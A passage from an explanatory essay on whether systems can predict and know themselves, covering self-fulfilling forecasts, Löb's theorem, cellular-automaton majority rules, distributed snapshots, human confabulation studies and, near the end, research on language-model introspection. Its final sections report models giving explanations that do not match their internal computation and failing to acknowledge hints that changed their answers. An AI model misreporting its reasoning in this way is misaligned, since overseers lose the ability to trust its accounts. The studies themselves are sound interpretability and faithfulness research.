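$$R(\hat{y}) = 0.7 - 0.4\hat{y}.$$

If the service publishes a forecast of 0.7, only 0.42 of the drivers use the bridge, so the forecast is wrong. A correct forecast must satisfy $\hat{y} = 0.7 - 0.4\hat{y}$, which gives $1.4\hat{y} = 0.7$, so $\hat{y} = 0.5$. If the service publishes 0.5, the outcome is $0.7 - 0.2 = 0.5$, and the forecast is correct even though every driver has seen it.

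Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model needs to know $R$, including how far people believe the forecast. A correct forecast may therefore exist without anyone being able to find it. In the bridge example, the service could find it by trial and error, publishing each day's outcome as the next day's forecast. After a first forecast of 0.7, the next would be 0.42, 0.532, 0.487 and so on, with the error shrinking by 60 per cent each time. If drivers reacted strongly enough, the errors would grow instead.

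The contrarian lamp has no fixed point because its forecast can only be 0 for "off" or 1 for "on", and neither is correct, since $R(0) = 1$ and $R(1) = 0$. Letting the computer display a probability helps only if the lamp responds gradually. If the lamp comes on with probability $1 - p$ when the display shows $p$, a forecast of 0.5 is correct. If it comes on whenever $p$ is below 0.5 and stays off otherwise, $R$ jumps from 1 to 0 at 0.5 and no forecast is correct.

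The same problem can occur with a crowd if the forecast is too coarse. Suppose the traffic service announces only whether a majority of drivers will use the bridge, and drivers treat "yes" as a forecast of 0.7 and "no" as a forecast of 0.3. The share who use the bridge is then 0.42 after a "yes" and 0.58 after a "no", so both announcements are wrong, although a numerical forecast of 0.5 would have been right. Rounding the outcome to the nearest whole driver causes a milder problem. With only five drivers, three use the bridge if the forecast is two, and two use it if the forecast is three. No forecast is exactly right, but an error of one driver hardly matters when there are thousands.

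In some economies, continuity is not enough. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

Sometimes more than one forecast would be correct. Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as in traffic, from people who do the same, as in a bank run. If everyone is of the second kind and believes the forecaster, either "there will be a run" or "there will be no run" can come true because people act on it. A good record in such cases is little evidence that the forecaster understands the system, because the forecasts help cause the outcomes. The same applies to someone who predicts "I will finish by Friday" and then works harder to be right.

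An AI model that affects what it predicts could influence which of several correct forecasts, or fixed points, comes true. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) describes a procedure that repeatedly holds the outcome fixed while the model chooses the best prediction for it. The resulting predictions are honest, and the model does not choose among fixed points to serve a goal. The one it reaches depends on accidents such as the starting point.

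### Can a reasoner prove that it is reliable?

A system that relies on its own predictions needs grounds to trust the reasoning behind them. The strongest would be its own proof that everything it proves is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that rules this out for any consistent proof system rich enough for ordinary arithmetic.

Write $\Box P$ for "the system can prove $P$". To trust its own proofs about $P$, the system has to prove $\Box P \to P$, or "if I can prove $P$, then $P$ is true". Löb's theorem is that if the system proves $\Box P \to P$, it also proves $P$ itself. The argument goes as follows:

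1. By the same method as a self-printing program, one can construct a sentence $L$ that is equivalent to $\Box L \to P$.
2. If $L$ has a proof, so does $\Box L \to P$. The system can check proofs, so it can also prove $\Box L$, and the two together give $P$. The system can follow this reasoning, so it proves $\Box L \to \Box P$.
3. Suppose the system also proves $\Box P \to P$. Then it proves $\Box L \to P$.
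4. That statement is equivalent to $L$, so the system has proved $L$. By checking the proof, it also proves $\Box L$.
5. From $\Box L$ and $\Box L \to P$, it proves $P$.

A system that proved $\Box P \to P$ (if the system can prove $P$, then $P$ is true) for every statement $P$ would therefore prove every statement, including $0 = 1$. A consistent system can prove this implication only for statements that it can also prove.

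This limit doesn't make the system unreliable or stop it from accepting a particular proof once it has found one. The system can also prove that some weaker systems are reliable. A stronger system may be able to prove that this one is reliable, but then someone has to trust the stronger system. A general proof of the system's own reliability would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system can also prove that it is reliable.

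In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a different basis for self-trust. Their method gives each mathematical statement a probability, even before proving or disproving it, and revises that probability over time. They treat the probabilities as market prices, so a statement with probability 0.8 costs 80 cents and pays a dollar if it is true. Simulated traders look for patterns in the prices, and the method sets prices so that no trader using an efficient computation can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

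Garrabrant and colleagues find such prices with the fixed-point theorem that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had used for public forecasts. They require each trader's purchases to change continuously with the prices, which excludes traders that switch abruptly, as the lamp with a threshold does. They prove that the method's probabilities become well calibrated under certain conditions, so that about 80 per cent of the statements it gives a probability of 0.8 turn out to be true.

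The method can also handle statements about its own probabilities. One example is a sentence equivalent to "the probability of this sentence today is below 0.5". If the probability is clearly below 0.5, the sentence is true and traders should buy it. If it is clearly above, the sentence is false and they should sell. As the sentence is restated for each new day, its probability gets closer and closer to 0.5, where traders can't reliably tell whether it is above or below.

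The method comes to treat its later probabilities as trustworthy, but it never proves that it is reliable, so it doesn't get around Löb's theorem. Roughly, if it learns that it will later assign a statement a probability above 0.8, it now assigns that statement a probability of at least about 0.8. If its axioms are consistent, it also comes to assign a high probability to the claim that they produce no contradiction in proofs up to any length it can compute, even though it cannot prove that they never will.

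All these guarantees concern the long run. The method may be badly wrong for any finite period, and Garrabrant and colleagues give no useful limit on its length. The algorithm is also far too slow for problems of practical size.

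## How parts can jointly measure a property of the whole

Breuer's theorem and the limits on self-prediction do not prevent a system from registering a coarse fact about its present state, such as whether most of its parts are on. But the information is spread across the parts, so something has to gather it.

### Patterns that the system itself uses

In *The Calculi of Emergence*, Crutchfield (1994) distinguishes patterns that only an outside observer detects from patterns that the system itself uses. Suppose a particle takes random steps on a plane, never directly reversing the previous one. Its path looks similar at large and small scales. An analyst may notice this similarity, but it doesn't affect where the particle goes next.

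Crutchfield calls the other case intrinsic emergence, and one of his examples is a capital market. Prices result from what all the traders do, and each trader uses them to decide what to buy or sell. The observer is a process inside the system that can use the pattern. It doesn't need an explicit model of the market, because Crutchfield uses "model" broadly enough to include one that is implicit in how something behaves.

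A price is a coarse property, since many sets of orders would produce the same price. Crutchfield assumes an efficient market, in which prices fully reflect all available information. But traders also respond to prices that are badly wrong, so a system's use of a pattern doesn't show that the pattern is an accurate measurement.

Some researchers think all emergence depends on the observer. Vega and Nowzari (2025), for example, call it ultimately subjective in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*. In *Emergence and Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Systems and Observers*, Abrahão and Zenil (2021) prove that whether a finite deterministic system's behaviour counts as emergent depends on the observer's formal theory, unless new information builds up so fast that every theory eventually fails.

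Intrinsic emergence seems easier to identify, because one can interfere with a pattern and see whether the system behaves differently. If an exchange stopped showing prices, its traders would act differently at once. Vega and Nowzari mention a race in Chicago in which more than 75,000 rubber ducks float down a river and appear to flock. The ducks don't respond to the flock, so there is no response to interrupt.

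### The majority problem

An exchange can collect orders in one place. To study what parts can do without such a centre, researchers use a ring of cells, each in state 0 or 1. All the cells update together by the same rule, and each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of nearby cells. The number of cells is odd, so there is always a majority. The task is for every cell to end at 1 if most cells started at 1, and at 0 otherwise. An observer could then read the ring's starting majority from any single cell.

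According to *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees*, this is hard because the cells are indistinguishable, so none can serve as a centre, and each holds only one bit, so none can count.

The obvious rule, in which each cell adopts the majority among itself and its two neighbours, can fail to show every cell which value is in the majority across the ring. Take the ring 1110100, in which the last cell is next to the first and 1s outnumber 0s four to three. After one step it becomes 1111000 and stays that way, because every cell agrees with at least one neighbour. An observer at the sixth cell finds only 0s nearby and would wrongly conclude that 0s are in the majority.

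A rule by Peter Gács, Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin does much better. A cell at 0 takes the majority value among itself and the cells one and three places to its left, while a cell at 1 uses the cells one and three places to its right. The rule correctly classifies about 82 per cent of random starting arrangements on a ring of 149 cells, according to *Two-state, r=1 Cellular Automaton that Classifies Density* (Capcarrere, Sipper and Tomassini, 1996). *Gene Expression Programming* describes two rules, found by evolutionary search, that scored 82.513 and 82.55 per cent, higher than any rule people had written by then.

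These scores depend on which arrangements are used in the test. If a coin toss sets each cell, most arrangements are close to a tie, which makes them hard to classify. *Density Classification Quality of the Traffic-majority Rules* (Redeker, 2014) reports that the Gács–Kurdyumov–Levin rule scores 97 per cent across the range of densities, where density is the share of cells at 1. *Density Classification with Non-Unitary Quantum Cellular Automata* (2024) reports a score of about 70 per cent for the same rule when the density is close to one half.

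Mark Land and Richard Belew had been evolving rules of this kind themselves, and their difficulty in finding better ones led them to ask whether a perfect rule exists. In 1995 they proved that no two-state rule with a fixed neighbourhood classifies every arrangement correctly on every size of ring. *Necessary conditions for density classification by cellular automata* helps to explain why by proving that a perfect classifier must keep the number of 1s constant.

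Suppose a perfect rule turned some arrangement of a small ring into one with more 1s. We could build a large ring from many copies of that arrangement, then add a solid block of 0s or 1s just long enough to put 0s ahead by one. A perfect rule has to leave an all-0 or all-1 ring unchanged, so it changes the solid block only near the ends. Nearly every copy gains at least one 1, so with enough copies 1s are now in the majority. Since the rule depends only on the current arrangement, the ring must then become all 1s, which is the wrong answer because it started with more 0s. By the same argument with 0s and 1s exchanged, the rule can't reduce the number of 1s either. But if the number of 1s never changes, a ring that starts with a mixture can never become all 1s.

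Majority is not always harder to measure than other properties. A one-bit recorder connected to every other bit could register majority but not parity, whereas here a single rule can solve parity but not majority. *A sequential solution to the density classification task using an intermediate alphabet* (2024) reports that the parity task is solved by a single rule in which each cell reads four neighbours on either side.

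### Changing the form of the answer

Capcarrere and colleagues found a rule that keeps the number of 1s constant and still gives the right answer every time, because the answer is a pattern instead of a uniform ring. If $s_i(t)$ is the state of cell $i$ at step $t$, then

$$s_i(t+1) = \begin{cases} s_{i-1}(t) & \text{if } s_i(t) = 0 \\ s_{i+1}(t) & \text{if } s_i(t) = 1. \end{cases}$$

A cell at 0 copies its left neighbour and a cell at 1 copies its right neighbour. This is rule 184, also called the traffic rule, because each 1 behaves like a car that moves one place to the right whenever that place is empty.

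Blocks of adjacent 0s drift to the right and blocks of adjacent 1s drift to the left. When two such blocks meet, they shorten each other until at most one is left. Capcarrere and colleagues prove that a ring of $N$ cells settles within $N/2$ steps, rounded up. From then on 0s and 1s alternate, except for one or more blocks in which the majority state occurs at least twice in a row. The ring 1110100 settles after a single step:

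| Step | Ring | Cells that hold the "11" pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1110100 | not yet settled |
| 1 | 1101010 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 1010101 | 7 and 1 |
| 3 | 0101011 | 6 and 7 |
| 4 | 1010110 | 5 and 6 |

The pair moves one cell to the left at each step, although individual 1s move only to the right. The cluster of stopped cars in the Japanese stadium moved backward in the same way.

An observer who reads one cell and its neighbours once will usually learn nothing about which state is in the majority, because only two of the seven cells belong to the pair at any moment. The other five have neighbourhoods of 010 or 101, which also occur when 0s are in the majority.

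An observer with a memory does better, even without reading any neighbours. From step 1, the first cell cycles through the states 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. It is at 1 twice in a row whenever the pair passes, and never at 0 twice in a row. If 0s were in the majority, the reverse would be true.

But the observer has to ignore the first few steps. The seventh cell is 0 at both step 0 and step 1, which would falsely indicate a majority of 0s. To know when the ring has settled, the observer needs a clock and an upper limit on the ring's size. After it settles, the pair may take up to $N-1$ more steps to arrive.

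The cells have no such memory or clock. In Crutchfield's terms, rule 184 alone gives an outside observer a pattern to read, but intrinsic emergence requires something in the ring that responds to the pair. *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules* (Fuks, 1997) adds this response by switching to the local majority rule once the ring has settled. The pair then grows at both ends, so that 1101010 becomes 1110101, then 1111011 and finally 1111111, when every cell holds the answer. This doesn't contradict Land and Belew, because the solution uses two rules, but the moment to switch depends on the size of the ring.

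Fatès (2013), in *Turing, symmetry breakings and patterns*, removes the need for a timer by mixing the two rules at random. At each step, each cell applies the traffic rule with a high probability and the local majority rule otherwise. Once no two 1s are adjacent, or no two 0s are, the ring is certain to end in whichever state is in the majority at that point. The answer is wrong if the local majority rule has already erased so many cells of one kind that the majority has changed since the start. Using that rule less often therefore makes the system more accurate but also slower, as 10,000 trials on a ring of 149 cells showed:

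| Probability of using the majority rule | Correct | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.4% | 517 |
| 0.01 | 91.0% | 4,950 |
| 0.005 | 93.4% | 9,981 |

A cell in a finished ring holds the right answer in most trials, but an observer at that cell can't tell from its neighbourhood that the ring has finished. Three 1s in a row look the same in a uniform ring as in a temporary block.

Sipper, Capcarrere and Ronald (1998), in *A Simple Cellular Automaton that Solves the Density and Ordering Problems*, made the answer easy to read by cutting the ring open. They put a permanent 0 at the left end and a permanent 1 at the right end, then applied rule 184. The 1s pile up on the right, so 1110100 becomes 0001111 after five steps, and the middle cell shows the majority from then on. Sipper and colleagues conclude that density is not intrinsically hard to compute, since the difficulty depends on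 the form of the answer and the shape of the grid. This seems right, but these solutions all add a clock, randomness or a cell with a special position, which the original ring lacked.

One can also change which cells read which. In *Non-trivial automata networks do exist that solve the global majority problem*, Balbi, Perrot and colleagues (2026) keep the local majority rule and describe a network in which one cell reads every cell, including itself, while each of the others copies its predecessor. In a network of $n$ cells, every cell holds the right answer within $n$ steps. Other networks succeed without any cell reading every cell, but some of their cells read all but two. Balbi and colleagues don't know whether the task is possible if each cell can read only up to a fixed number of cells, however large the network grows.

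### Taking a snapshot while the system runs

In the majority problem, the cells work out which state most of them started in, but many systems have to measure themselves while they keep doing other work. *Distributed Snapshots*, by K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport (1985), showed how computers without a shared clock can do this.

Suppose account A holds 100 and account B holds 50, on separate computers. A sends 20 to B. While the transfer is in transit, A holds 80 and B still holds 50, so someone who adds the two balances gets 130 instead of the true total of 150. Someone who reads A before the transfer leaves and B after it arrives gets 170.

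Chandy and Lamport's method uses special messages called markers. It assumes that no message gets lost and that messages between two computers arrive in the order in which they left. If B starts the snapshot while the 20 is in transit, it goes as follows:

1. B records its balance of 50, sends a marker to A, and begins to record whatever arrives from A.
2. A receives the marker, records its balance of 80, and sends a marker back.
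3. The 20 reaches B before A's marker does, because it left first. B adds it to its balance as usual, but also records it as money in transit.
4. A's marker arrives, and B stops recording.

The recorded total is $80 + 50 + 20 = 150$. If A had started the snapshot after sending the money, B would have received the 20 before the marker, and the two recorded balances would have been 80 and 70. Either way, the accounts can keep operating during the snapshot.

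The computers still record their states at different moments, so the snapshot may describe a combination that never existed. Suppose one computer records that its lamp is on and then switches it off. A second computer then switches its own lamp on, just before the marker arrives. The snapshot shows both lamps on, although they were never on together. Snapshots are reliable for totals that never change, like the money here, and for conditions that last once they begin, such as a deadlock, in which every program is waiting for another. If the snapshot shows a deadlock, the system is still deadlocked when the snapshot is complete. But a snapshot could miss a brief fault, or show one that never occurred.

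A snapshot can hold far more detail than a majority, but this doesn't conflict with Breuer's theorem, because the snapshot doesn't include the state of the memory that holds its own records.

### Quorum sensing

Many bacteria measure how crowded they are, a process called quorum sensing. In *Vibrio fischeri*, which lives in the light organ of a small squid, each bacterium releases a signalling molecule that builds up as the population grows. When enough of it binds to a receptor inside the cells, they switch on the genes that produce light and make more of the signal. This saves energy because the bacteria glow only when they are numerous. Each bacterium responds to the concentration around it, without counting the others.

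This is a clear case of intrinsic emergence, but what the bacteria measure is open to dispute. The microbiologist Rosemary Redfield argued in 2002 that the signal may mainly indicate how quickly molecules drift away from a cell, which matters to a cell about to release enzymes that take a lot of energy to make. A high concentration can mean many neighbours or a small enclosed space. In 2009 James Boedicker and colleagues confined bacteria of another species in tiny droplets and found that groups of one to three cells could switch on quorum-sensing genes. The bacteria detect the signal's concentration, which indicates population size only where the surroundings are roughly constant.

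Rock ants use a quorum when they move to a new nest. Scouts lead nestmates to a promising site one at a time, which is slow. Once a scout finds enough ants there, it starts carrying nestmates instead, which is about three times faster. Stephen Pratt (2005) found that scouts judge the number by how often they bump into other ants. The quorum slows the move, but it keeps the colony from committing to a site until several ants have visited it.

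### Delay, communication and lost detail

Some delay is unavoidable. If cells respond only to their immediate neighbours, information moves at most one cell per step, so on a ring of 149 cells it takes 74 steps to arrive from the far side. When the majority is narrow, a single cell there can decide it, so no rule can reliably give the answer sooner. Rule 184 settles within 75 steps, close to this limit, but an observer at a fixed place may have to wait another 148 steps for a pair to pass. If something outside the ring changes the cells in the meantime, the answer may be out of date.

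*Simply modified GKL density classifiers that reach consensus faster* (2019) proposes time to consensus as a second measure of performance. Some of its variants of the Gács–Kurdyumov–Levin rule reach consensus more than twice as fast as the original, with comparable accuracy.

More connections reduce the delay but increase the communication. If every cell reads every other, the local majority rule finishes in one step, but a ring of 149 cells needs more than 22,000 connections. A snapshot of 100 computers with a channel in each direction between every two of them needs 9,900 markers, not counting the messages needed to collect the records in one place.

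The methods also differ in how much detail they keep. Seven cells have 128 possible arrangements, and 64 of them end as 1111111 in Fuks's solution, so the final state doesn't show which cells were originally on. Rule 184 on its own preserves the exact number of 1s, which an observer could work out by counting the surplus 1s as they pass. Neither final state shows where a fault began.

### Knowing that everyone knows

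Even when every part has the right answer, each may be unable to rely on the others having it. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses (1990) proved that a group can't gain common knowledge of a new fact by sending messages if any of those messages might get lost.

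In the standard illustration, two generals will win only if they attack together, and they communicate by messengers whom the enemy may capture. Suppose a plan has them attack after some number of messages, never lets one attack alone, and uses the fewest messages of any such plan. The general who sends the last message can't tell whether it arrived, and so attacks either way. The other general must then attack even if the message never comes, so the plan would work without that message. This contradicts the assumption that the plan uses the fewest messages. A plan that never lets one general attack alone must therefore have them attack without any messages or never attack.

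The theorem applies when parts must be certain of acting together, whether generals, computers or AI agents. It doesn't prevent both generals from knowing the enemy's strength, or every cell in a ring from holding the majority. Repeated messages can make a failure to coordinate very unlikely, which is often good enough. Halpern and Moses describe weaker kinds of common knowledge that groups can reach under better conditions. For example, if every message arrives within a known time, everyone can learn a fact within a fixed interval of one another and know that this is so.

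## The view that self-knowledge is inferred from one's own behaviour

Several philosophers and psychologists think that people infer the reasons for their own actions instead of observing them directly. On their view, a woman who is asked why she took her job works out the reason from what she has said and done and from what she knows about why people take jobs, and a friend who knew the same facts would often give the same answer. She usually answers at once, which makes it seem as if she can observe her own mind, much as cells, bacteria and computers can measure a whole system because signals travel between its parts.

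The philosopher Gilbert Ryle defended a version of this view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued that people learn about themselves in much the same way they learn about others. They only have more evidence, because they are present for all of their own behaviour, including what they say silently to themselves.

The psychologist Daryl Bem turned the idea into a testable theory. He proposed that people partly infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, and that when internal cues are weak or ambiguous they are in the same position as an outside observer. He tested this using an experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959), who paid students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that a very dull task was fun. The students then rated the task on a scale from −5 to 5. The average rating was 1.35 among those paid $1 and −0.05 among those paid $20. Bem described the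 experiment to people who had not taken part and asked them to estimate the ratings. Their average estimates were 0.52 and −1.96. Both were too low, but they correctly put the $1 group higher, presumably because someone who praises a task for so little money probably means it. The students could therefore have inferred their ratings from their behaviour, though Bem's result doesn't prove that they did.

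Carruthers gives the most developed modern version of this view in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He thinks people understand themselves with the same mental faculty they use to understand others. This faculty receives sights, sounds, bodily feelings, mental images and inner speech, but not judgements or decisions themselves. If the words "I'll go to the shop" run through someone's head, she interprets them as a decision, much as she would if another person had said them aloud. The interpretation is so fast that it feels like direct knowledge. Carruthers accepts that people have a lot of private evidence about themselves, such as their inner speech, but denies that they have direct access to the thoughts behind it.

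### Mistaken explanations in people

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected the best-known evidence for this view. In one study, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent chose the one on the far right and 12 per cent the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

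Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by consulting common theories about what causes what. For example, people might say they preferred a pair of stockings for its softer knit, but not for its position on the right, because only the knit seems a plausible reason. If so, people should be right and wrong about the causes of their choices in the same cases as outside observers. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving students different versions of a job application from a woman called Jill, varying details such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee at her interview. The students rated Jill and said how much each detail had affected their ratings, while outsiders who had not seen the application guessed how such details would affect someone. The two groups' answers agreed closely, but neither matched the details' real effects, except on ratings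 of Jill's intelligence, where both groups were about right. Critics later reanalysed the data and argued that the students did have some access to the causes of their ratings.

The stocking study also allows a milder reading. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reassessment, argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is about. A shopper who says that one pair felt softer may be correctly reporting how it felt, even if it felt softer only because she handled it last. No shopper could have discovered the position effect by examining her own choice, however good her introspection, because the effect is visible only in the totals. About 21 of the 52 shoppers chose the pair on the right, when an even split would have given 13.

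People with split brains give more dramatic explanations of their own behaviour. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the nerve fibres that connect the two halves of the brain. In most of these patients only the left half can speak, and it sees only what lies to the right of the point the patient is looking at. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left half of a teenage patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half. They asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left half controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel. The speaking half had not seen the snow, but when the researchers asked about the shovel, he said you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

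The patient showed no sign of guessing, so a confabulation can feel like knowledge to the person who gives it. But surgery had cut the route that would normally have carried information about the snow to the half of the brain that speaks. The case shows that a brain can cover up missing information without the person noticing, but it doesn't show how much information is missing in everyone else.

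Healthy people make similar mistakes. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three times per participant, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent when the researchers included every later sign of suspicion. When participants did not notice a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

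These participants were explaining the photograph in front of them, which is output observation. Forgetting may account for some of the errors, since a participant who no longer remembered the original face could explain only the photograph. The experiment also revived a neglected subject. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) noted in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that psychologists constantly cited Nisbett and Wilson's article, but no experimental programme was continuing its work.

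Confabulation doesn't require a motive to deceive oneself. In *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn consider whether people repress unwanted thoughts, but conclude that failures of self-knowledge more often occur because much of the mind is inaccessible to consciousness.

### When people's reports are reliable

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that the reliability of a report depends on what people are asked and when. They argued that people can accurately report the information in their attention at the time, and do so best by thinking aloud during a task or answering immediately afterwards. Reports become unreliable when people have to reconstruct something they have forgotten, or explain a cause they never attended to, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had to.

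People doing mental arithmetic can report their intermediate results but not the process that retrieves the facts they use. Someone who multiplies 24 by 36 aloud might say "144", then "720", then "864". She needs the first two numbers to get the third, so we have good reason to believe that she had them in mind. But if we ask how she knew that four times six is 24, she can only say that she remembered it.

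Nisbett and Wilson made a similar distinction. They accepted that people know more than observers do about their own sensations, emotions, plans and focus of attention, but doubted that people have such knowledge of the processes that cause their judgements and behaviour. A person may therefore be right that she is angry but wrong about why.

Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) challenged even the scepticism about access to decision processes. They repeated the experiment with swapped photographs, but for some choices a trained interviewer first helped participants to recall the moment of choosing in detail. With this help, participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps. Petitmengin and colleagues agree with Nisbett and Wilson that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but think that people can become aware of it with guidance. Their result shows that the original failures were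 not inevitable, but it is weaker evidence of access to the decision process itself, because going over the choice may have strengthened participants' memory of the face.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A language model offers an opportunity that psychologists lack, because researchers can compare what it says about a calculation with the activations that produced the answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku and the sum 36 + 59. They found two main paths:

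1. One path works with rough sizes. It treats the problem as adding something near 36 to something near 60, and arrives at a total near 92.
2. The other path works with last digits. It has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The researchers also found the model using the last-digit component in other text, to predict that the year in a journal citation would be 1995. When they replaced that component with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which shows that the component helps produce the digit.

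When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the standard school method, but the researchers found no sign of it in the activations. They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain by imitating the mostly human-written explanations in its training text, while the paths that do the adding developed because they gave correct answers, and nothing in this process forced the explanations to match the calculations.

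The example fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory well. Claude gave a plausible account of how someone would add two numbers, and a person who had never seen the activations would have given the same one. The account was partly right, since 6 and 9 do determine the last digit.

But a model that gives a wrong account of its mechanism may still have access to some of its internal states. The woman who can't say how she retrieved "24" can still report the number. Similarly, a model that can't report that it uses two paths might still be able to report that it had a total near 92 in its activations. The researchers asked only about the method, so the answer isn't evidence either way. Testing for such access would require changing an internal state and checking whether the model's reports change with it, as in concept injection. The traced paths are also only a partial account of what happened inside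 the model, and a single sum isn't enough to establish how often its explanations are wrong.

### Hints that change a model's answer

Claude gave its explanation after the answer. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought first, and because this text can help produce the answer, it is more likely to be an accurate explanation. Researchers test its accuracy by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions the hint when the hint changes its answer.

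Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models, most of them open-weight models from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. Models switched 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that consist of added text. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

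By this measure the models acknowledged the hint 69.7 per cent of the time. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not do consistently better. Young also used a second method, which accepted any reasoning that contained certain key phrases and referred the remaining cases to three other models. The two methods gave very different results for some hints:

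| Source of the hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the key-phrase method |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

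The gap for the professor's opinion probably arises because a model can mention the professor without saying that the opinion affected its answer. The mention may be enough to show that a hint was present, but it doesn't explain why the model changed its answer. The wording of the hints also seems to matter. Young found a much higher acknowledgement rate for DeepSeek-R1 than an earlier study had, and suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference.

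Some of the unacknowledged hints may have had no effect. Young compared each hinted answer with a single answer to the plain question, and did not try adding an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint. A model whose answers varied between runs might have switched to the hinted answer even without the hint, in which case not mentioning the hint was correct. This is unlikely to explain most of the omissions, but it makes the exact percentages less informative.

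Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers for hint-related words. They appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B were 93 per cent and zero. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress any mention of it. A simpler explanation is that final answers to multiple-choice questions are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning, whether or not it concerns a hint.

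A model that acknowledged every hint would still not demonstrate privileged access. The hint is in the prompt, so an outsider who saw the prompt and both answers could easily guess why the answer changed. These experiments are useful for testing whether a model discloses an influence visible in its input, but the model could do this perfectly by reading the prompt and applying common sense.

### Do models know their own sense of grammar?

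A stricter test needs something that differs from one model to the next. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used models' preferences between pairs of similar sentences, one of them grammatical and the other not, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". There are two ways to find out which sentence a model prefers. One is to calculate the probability that it assigns to each:

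$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

This number is positive if the model is more likely to produce the first sentence, and its size shows how strong the preference is. The other way is to ask the model which sentence is better English and measure how strongly it favours one reply. If the model answers using the same knowledge it writes with, the two measurements should agree.

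All 21 models chose the grammatical sentence more often than chance by both methods. But on the 294 pairs hard enough to produce disagreement, the correlation between the two measurements did not exceed 0.25 for any model.

A weak correlation could still reflect some self-access if each model's replies fitted its own probabilities better than they fitted other models' probabilities. But similar models have similar preferences, and every model is most similar to itself, so its replies would tend to fit its own probabilities best even without special access to them. To allow for this, Song, Mahowald and Hu measured how similar each pair of models was and tested whether a model's replies fitted its own probabilities better than similarity alone would predict. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers their training started from.

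They found no such advantage. A second experiment, in which models chose between two next words, gave the same result, even for random strings of words with no correct answer. The models seem to have real knowledge about grammar that they use to answer questions, but it is at least partly separate from the knowledge they use to write.

The near-twin models assigned such similar probabilities that comparing them could hardly have revealed a small advantage. The comparison across all pairs of models is more informative, and it showed no advantage either. Song, Mahowald and Hu acknowledge that larger or closed models might do better, and the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

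### The temperature dispute and "lightweight" introspection

If people know themselves mainly by inference, it may seem unfair to demand more of a machine. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition that avoids this demand. Under this definition, a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and is causally linked to it. The causal link can pass through the model's own text.

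Comșa and Shanahan apply the definition to two cases from Google's Gemini models. In the first, Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and described its creative process, claiming to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. They conclude that the model was imitating the way human writers talk about their work rather than introspecting.

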